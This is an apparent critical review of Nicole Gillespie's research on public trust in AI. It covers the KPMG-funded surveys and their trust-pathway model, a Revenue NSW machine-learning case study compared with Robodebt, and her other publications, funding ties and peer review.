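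The two surveys used separate samples, so they cannot show how many people changed their minds. In Brazil, 49 per cent of people were worried about AI in the first survey and 75 per cent in the second. If both samples represent the country equally well, worry became more common there. The rise of 26 points could mean that 26 per cent of people started to worry and none stopped, or that 36 per cent started and 10 per cent stopped. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the results as general trends.

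This limits what they can conclude about the cause. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent over the same period, and suggests that greater exposure made people more aware of the tools' limitations. That is plausible, but in the 2025 survey, people who used AI more also trusted it more, with a correlation of .48. Both could be true if, for instance, people who trusted AI took it up first and then lost some of that trust. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people as they began to use AI.

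### Four pathways to trust

Gillespie and colleagues also used structural equation modelling to try to work out which beliefs matter most for trust. This method estimates several linked relationships at once while allowing for error in the survey measures. In their model, four groups of beliefs and experiences affect trust, which in turn affects acceptance, meaning how far people approve of the use of AI. The beliefs can also affect acceptance directly.

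A standardised coefficient measures the strength of each link. The coefficient of .43 between trust and acceptance means that when trust is one standard deviation higher, the model predicts acceptance .43 of a standard deviation higher, with the other factors held constant. A pathway's indirect effect on acceptance is its effect on trust multiplied by .43. The last column below shows the total effect, which is the sum of the indirect and direct effects.

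| Pathway | What it includes | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Institutional | Belief that laws and safeguards are adequate; confidence in the bodies that develop and use AI | .62 | .17 | .44 |
| Motivational | Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, skill in using it, and training | .11 | .12 | .17 |
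| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

Institutional beliefs have by far the strongest link with trust, and concern about risks has the weakest. The researchers think the small effect of concern helps explain why people use AI despite their fears. Together, the factors in the model account for 79 per cent of the variation in trust and 72 per cent of the variation in acceptance, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

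The figure of .62 may be too high, because some of it probably reflects people giving similar answers to similar questions. One of the institutional items was whether there are enough safeguards to "make me feel comfortable with the use of AI", and someone who agrees with that has come close to saying that they trust AI. Another was whether the law helps to make AI safe, which overlaps with the outcome in the model, since that combines trust with perceived trustworthiness, including whether AI is safe to use.

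The model assumes that faith in regulation produces trust, but the causation may also run the other way, since a person who already likes AI may assume that somebody is regulating it properly. The finding that most people can't name a single applicable rule makes this more likely. The researchers found no difference in the perceived adequacy of regulation between countries under the European Union's AI Act and other advanced economies. They say this was not a fair test of whether good law builds trust, because they collected their data before the Act's first obligations applied in February 2025.

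Gillespie and colleagues state in their appendix that causation "cannot and should not be inferred" from data of this kind. They defend their model by noting that it rests on earlier theory and research, and that a similar model fitted their 2022 data. The 2022 result shows that the associations are stable, but not which way any causation runs. They are less careful in the main text, where they call the pathways "drivers" that "influence" trust.

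The same difficulty affects their advice to employers. Melbourne Business School says that a lack of training, guidance and governance "appears to be fuelling" careless use of AI at work. But employees with AI training were more likely to report careless or inappropriate use than untrained employees (63 per cent against 46 per cent), and the difference persisted after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. Uploading company information or copyrighted material to public tools was also more common where employers had a policy on generative AI (56 per cent) or a ban (67 per cent) than where they had no policy (33 per cent). Employers may have written the rules because staff were already misusing the tools, or staff with rules may know when they are breaking them. The researchers suggest that trained employees may have formed bad habits before guidelines existed, and note that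 they also evaluate AI output more often. Any of these explanations could be right, but the figures are poor evidence that more training would reduce misuse.

On average across eight assurance mechanisms, 83 per cent of people said that assurance would make them more willing to trust AI, but they were predicting their own reactions. The right to keep one's data out of the system ranked highest, at 86 per cent, and assurance by an independent third party, the kind of service KPMG sells, ranked lowest, at 74 per cent. The partnership deserves credit for publishing this ranking, although 74 per cent is still a large majority. People may agree that a free safeguard would reassure them without changing what they do because of it. In an experiment, researchers could tell half the respondents that an outside body had checked a system, then compare the two halves' willingness to rely on it.

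### When more trust would be worse

The survey measures how much people trust AI but not how reliable the systems are, so it can't show whether a trust level of 46 per cent is too low. If a hiring system is biased against older applicants, for example, the 42 per cent who are willing to trust AI in human resources may already be too many.

Gillespie and colleagues write that high levels of trust and use "are not simply end goals", and recommend that employees learn to match their trust to what a system can do. Their model of AI use at work also gives evidence that trust can be risky. Trust was associated with slightly more frequent use (.05) but considerably less critical engagement, such as checking output and considering a tool's limitations (−.24). AI literacy was associated with both more frequent use and more critical engagement.

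The joint reports describe trust in AI as "a significant challenge" because so many people are wary, yet they call the fall in employees' trust since 2022 a "healthy recalibration". To tell a healthy fall from a harmful one, Gillespie's team would need to ask people about particular systems with known error rates and see whether they trust the more accurate ones more.

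## Articles from the surveys and her other research

Trust in AI is a smaller part of Gillespie's academic work than her partnership with KPMG might suggest. The University of Queensland lists nearly 50 of her journal articles from 2019, when the partnership began, to 2026. Nine of them concern AI or automated decisions. The rest cover subjects including charities, workplaces, tax, telehealth and the early detection of skin cancer. Only part of the AI work uses data from the joint surveys, though KPMG also helped pay for some research based on other data.

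### Publications close to the surveys

In *Trust in AI*, written for an academic book on AI in business, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) used the 2022 survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries to examine how companies can support trust in the AI they use. They found that trust was low, especially in advanced economies, although most people expected benefits. Concern about risks and support for regulation were common everywhere.

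The chapter's subtitle refers to "evidence of trust-supporting mechanisms". The evidence is that people in every country surveyed endorsed a set of principles and practices for trustworthy AI. This shows what people say they want from companies, but does not show whether any mechanism raises trust. The data predate ChatGPT and were more than two years old when the chapter came out. The chapter mainly gives other scholars an academic account of results that the team had already published with KPMG.

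In August 2026 Lockey and Gillespie published *Public Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a three-page article in the medical journal JAMA Network Open, on a subject close to the healthcare use case in the 2025 survey. Gillespie and several skin cancer researchers also interviewed dermatologists, general practitioners and melanographers (who photograph skin lesions) about AI for a 2024 article, and surveyed Australian dermatologists for another article, published in 2025.

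### Who is vulnerable, and whether assurance is enough

In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues found that earlier researchers had said little about who is vulnerable when they trust AI and to what, which matters if trust means accepting vulnerability. They organised the evidence around challenges for trust that AI creates or makes worse, then built a matrix of the vulnerabilities that each challenge creates for different groups. For example, when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system, she risks her reputation and her patient risks his health.

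Gillespie and a partly different team later examined three such challenges for government in a case study in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026). When a system acts autonomously, as in a parole decision, it may be unclear who is accountable for a mistake. When a system keeps learning after its release, it may treat similar people differently from one month to the next. When nobody can follow a system's reasoning, citizens can't get the explanation that public bodies normally owe them. Large collections of personal data also put privacy at risk.

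Lockey, Gillespie and eight others looked at one remedy, assurance mechanisms, in a study of AI that screens job applicants, which they presented at the Academy of Management's 2022 meeting. Their title, *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, gives their conclusion that trust in these systems requires assurance but that assurance alone doesn't secure it. This usefully qualifies the joint reports, which recommend assurance and record only that people expect it to help. The finding that assurance is necessary could still suit KPMG. The University of Queensland lists the study as a conference abstract, not a full journal article, so it deserves less weight than the articles that follow.

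### Robodebt and Revenue NSW

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and System Destructiveness* (2021), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Gillespie and three colleagues, examines Robodebt, an automated scheme through which Australia's federal welfare agency sent debt notices to people on benefits. Some of the notices were wrong, and the scheme caused widespread distress and turned out to be unlawful. The five published a version of the paper for teaching in 2024. They had also worked on a 2020 guide to AI for government leaders, which the University of Queensland published with the software company SAP, so KPMG is not the only firm involved in Gillespie's advice on AI.

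In the 2026 study, Smith and colleagues asked how government leaders can show people that their use of AI is trustworthy. They studied a successful case, Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the state of New South Wales.

Revenue NSW had also got into trouble with automation. The agency can take an overdue fine directly from the debtor's bank account by issuing a garnishee order. Automation raised the number of these orders from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, although only 2 per cent succeeded. The software ignored whether the debtor could afford to pay, and complaints surged. The state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies, found that Revenue NSW had acted unlawfully by removing human judgement from the process.

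In 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable debtors. The model compares each debtor with people known to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes such as age, address, type of offence and time in prison. Staff had noticed that repayment dropped sharply once the predicted likelihood of vulnerability passed 70 per cent. The agency takes people above its threshold off the garnishee list, and a caseworker contacts them to discuss alternatives, such as a drug rehabilitation or education programme.

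Smith and colleagues attribute the model's acceptance to six practices. The agency gave it a benevolent purpose, was open about its faults, brought in several kinds of expertise, tested it rigorously, left decisions to people, and kept it in line with the law and outside oversight. These practices cover the familiar qualities of ability, benevolence and integrity.

Managers at the agency met regularly with the Ombudsman, Legal Aid and union delegates and, as one manager put it, "shared our dirty laundry". A senior leader said that this openness lowered trust at first and raised it later. The agency also volunteered for an early trial of the state's new AI assurance framework. The same leader contrasted this with box-ticking: "My committee doesn't understand anything, but I have a committee." Gillespie and KPMG ask people in their joint surveys whether assurance would increase their trust,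 but people can't easily tell from outside whether assurance is more than box-ticking.

The developers chose decision trees, whose steps they could trace, over neural networks, which are often more accurate. One version of the model is in daily use while another keeps learning. Staff compare the two at least every three months and switch only if the newer version is more accurate and they can still explain it. The developers left out gender and ethnicity, which did not improve the predictions.

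The agency even asked for a change in the law to remove its power to seek prison for people who didn't pay fines. This fits Gillespie's older view that voluntary controls are better for trust than imposed ones, though public criticism gave the agency good reason to volunteer.

Smith and colleagues then compare the model with Robodebt.

| | Robodebt | Revenue NSW's model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recover money from people on benefits | Spare vulnerable people from automatic deductions |
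| Method | Fixed rules applied to inadequate data | Predictions that staff regularly tested |
| Outside views | Officials left out key bodies and ignored critics | Managers looked for critics during development |
| Human role | Nobody corrected decisions before they took effect | Staff could overrule the model |
| Law | Conflicted with legislation | Managers took legal advice and sought narrower powers |

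The two systems differ in every row, so the comparison can't show which practice made the difference. The first row may account for most of it. Robodebt demanded money from people, while the new model could only excuse them from a deduction. One of its developers said winning support was "incredibly easy" because the goal was to reduce harm, and that a model for choosing whom to garnishee would have been "a completely different story". Systems of that second kind, which include many of the AI systems that worry people, are the harder test of the six practices.

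### Whether the model earned the public's trust

The researchers had no direct measure of public trust, and for privacy reasons they could not interview the people the model assessed. Their best substitute was the number of complaints about garnisheeing, which fell by 87 per cent, from 214 in 2015–16 to 28 in 2019–20. The Ombudsman attributed the fall to the model, but the agency made other changes in the same years. In 2016 it began leaving a protected minimum balance in each account, which would by itself have removed one of the best reasons to complain.

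Human discretion probably contributed less to the fall in complaints than the list of six practices implies. From 2019, an officer checked a traffic-light summary and approved the garnishee orders if every light was green. The agency spent four years revising this summary because of concerns that the officer was "rubber-stamping" the list. Complaints had already dropped by then.

The model's accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Smith and colleagues report a figure of 96 per cent and attribute it to continuous improvement, but their notes date the test to 2018, the year the model was introduced. The test measured how well the model identified people whom staff would have judged vulnerable. If staff tended to overlook a certain kind of hardship, the model could miss it too and still score well.

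They also write that no error by the model could disadvantage a customer. A person wrongly flagged as vulnerable only escapes automatic deductions, but a vulnerable person whom the model misses can be disadvantaged, because the agency goes ahead with enforcement against people the model predicts are not vulnerable. The protected balance and a manual review reduce this risk but don't remove it. The size of the risk is hard to judge because the article reports a high rate of "false negatives" but defines them as people wrongly classed as vulnerable, who are normally called false positives.

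The 14 interviewees were seven people from Revenue NSW and seven from central government, including privacy and information regulators and a politician. The agency helped arrange access, its staff checked the paper, and the senior executive responsible approved it for publication. Checking facts with participants is normal in case studies, but an executive's approval makes embarrassing findings less likely to be published. The researchers also picked the case because it was well received, and the agency's own government named it an exemplar of trustworthy AI.

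They acknowledge the lack of a direct measure, the reliance on memory and the difficulty of generalising from one case. But this was one of eight cases in a larger project, and they report finding the same practices in several of the others. They also cite the joint surveys' figures on assurance to argue that the practices would work elsewhere, but these figures are people's forecasts of their own reactions and add little to the evidence from the cases.

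The study also had a funding link to KPMG. It was supported by a University of Queensland grant and a "University of Melbourne-KPMG Chair in Trust grant" awarded to Gillespie, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest. The second grant's name connects KPMG's money to the Melbourne chair more plainly than the chair's official title does. Still, KPMG has no obvious stake in whether the state agency's model succeeded, and the agency built it without hiring an outside firm.

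### Tax, charities and public money

One of Gillespie's articles outside AI is about corporate tax, a field in which KPMG sells advice. Mattia Anesa, Gillespie and two colleagues published *The Legitimation of Corporate Tax Minimization* in Accounting, Organizations and Society in 2019. It examines how companies' efforts to pay as little tax as possible came to be accepted as proper. The team had presented earlier versions at conferences in 2015 and 2016, so Gillespie took up the subject before KPMG funded her chair. She continued with it afterwards in a 2020 conference paper with Anesa and another of the co-authors. This is slight evidence that the partnership did not steer her away from a topic sensitive for the firm.

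Her work on charities is more relevant to the theory of trust. Matthew Hornsey, Gillespie and colleagues found in *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (2020) that consumers react more negatively to an ethical breach when a nonprofit commits it. A good reputation can therefore make a scandal worse, which fits Gillespie's description of presumptive trust as powerful but fragile. In another 2020 article, she and two of the same colleagues tracked public trust in nonprofits across countries and over time, and found "no global crisis". That result covers only one sector, but it helps correct the idea that people are losing trust in everything.

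The University of Melbourne lists two government research grants for Gillespie from 2025, one on hybrid work and the other on how workers and AI can be creative together. At least some of her future work on AI will therefore not depend on KPMG.

### Writing for managers and the public

Gillespie and her co-authors have publicised the surveys in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Their first article there, in October 2020, reported that Australians had low trust in AI and wanted better regulation. Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues (2023) wrote the second about employees in the 17-country survey, under a headline stating that "only half of us" would trust AI at work.

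They found 48 per cent of employees wary of trusting AI at work. This was lower than the 61 per cent of people in the same survey who were wary of AI overall, although the headline makes it sound bad. Most employees preferred managers to make decisions with some help from AI than with none. The most popular arrangements gave the human either 75 or 50 per cent of the say. People were less comfortable with AI that monitored them or assessed their performance. Seventy-seven per cent were concerned about job losses, and only 29 per cent thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. Managers were more comfortable with AI than other employees were, which could cause friction, since managers usually decide whether to adopt it.

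The article ends with advice for organisations. On average, 97 per cent of people called each of the team's principles and practices important for their trust (95 per cent in the 2026 case study), and Gillespie and colleagues treat this as a "blueprint". Agreement this high is of limited use to a manager deciding which safeguards to pay for first, because nearly everyone rates every item as important. A survey that made people choose between safeguards, or weigh them against cost and convenience, would be more useful.

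The body of the article refers to "our new, 17-country study" without mentioning KPMG. The copy on the news site Route Fifty includes the firm's name in Gillespie's job title at the end.

The media page of Gillespie and colleagues features another first-person article, on the 2025 survey. Its headline is that most people use AI "regularly" at work, but according to its opening sentence, only a third use it weekly or daily.

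Gillespie's 2013 article for managers appeared in MIT Sloan Management Review. Neither the University of Queensland's list of her work, which runs to 2026, nor Melbourne Business School's selection includes an article in Harvard Business Review.

### What referees have checked

The research on particular organisations and systems has had the most scrutiny. Information Systems Journal received *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* in April 2024 and accepted it 18 months later, after peer review and revision. The Robodebt and tax studies also appeared in academic journals.

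The best-known survey results have had less outside review. The fall in trust since 2022, the four pathways to trust, the figures on misuse of AI at work and the ranking of assurance mechanisms all come from the 2025 report. The 2025 chapter can't confirm them, because its data end in 2022, and a three-page article on health care can cover only a small part of them. Referees at a psychology journal would probably have asked for a test of measurement invariance and might have objected to the word "drivers". The team's appendices let readers raise these points themselves, but the results didn't need approval from anyone outside the project before they reached the press.

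Peer review also has limits. Referees accepted the Revenue NSW study's claim that the model's errors couldn't harm anyone, and their approval of the study doesn't cover the joint surveys it cites.
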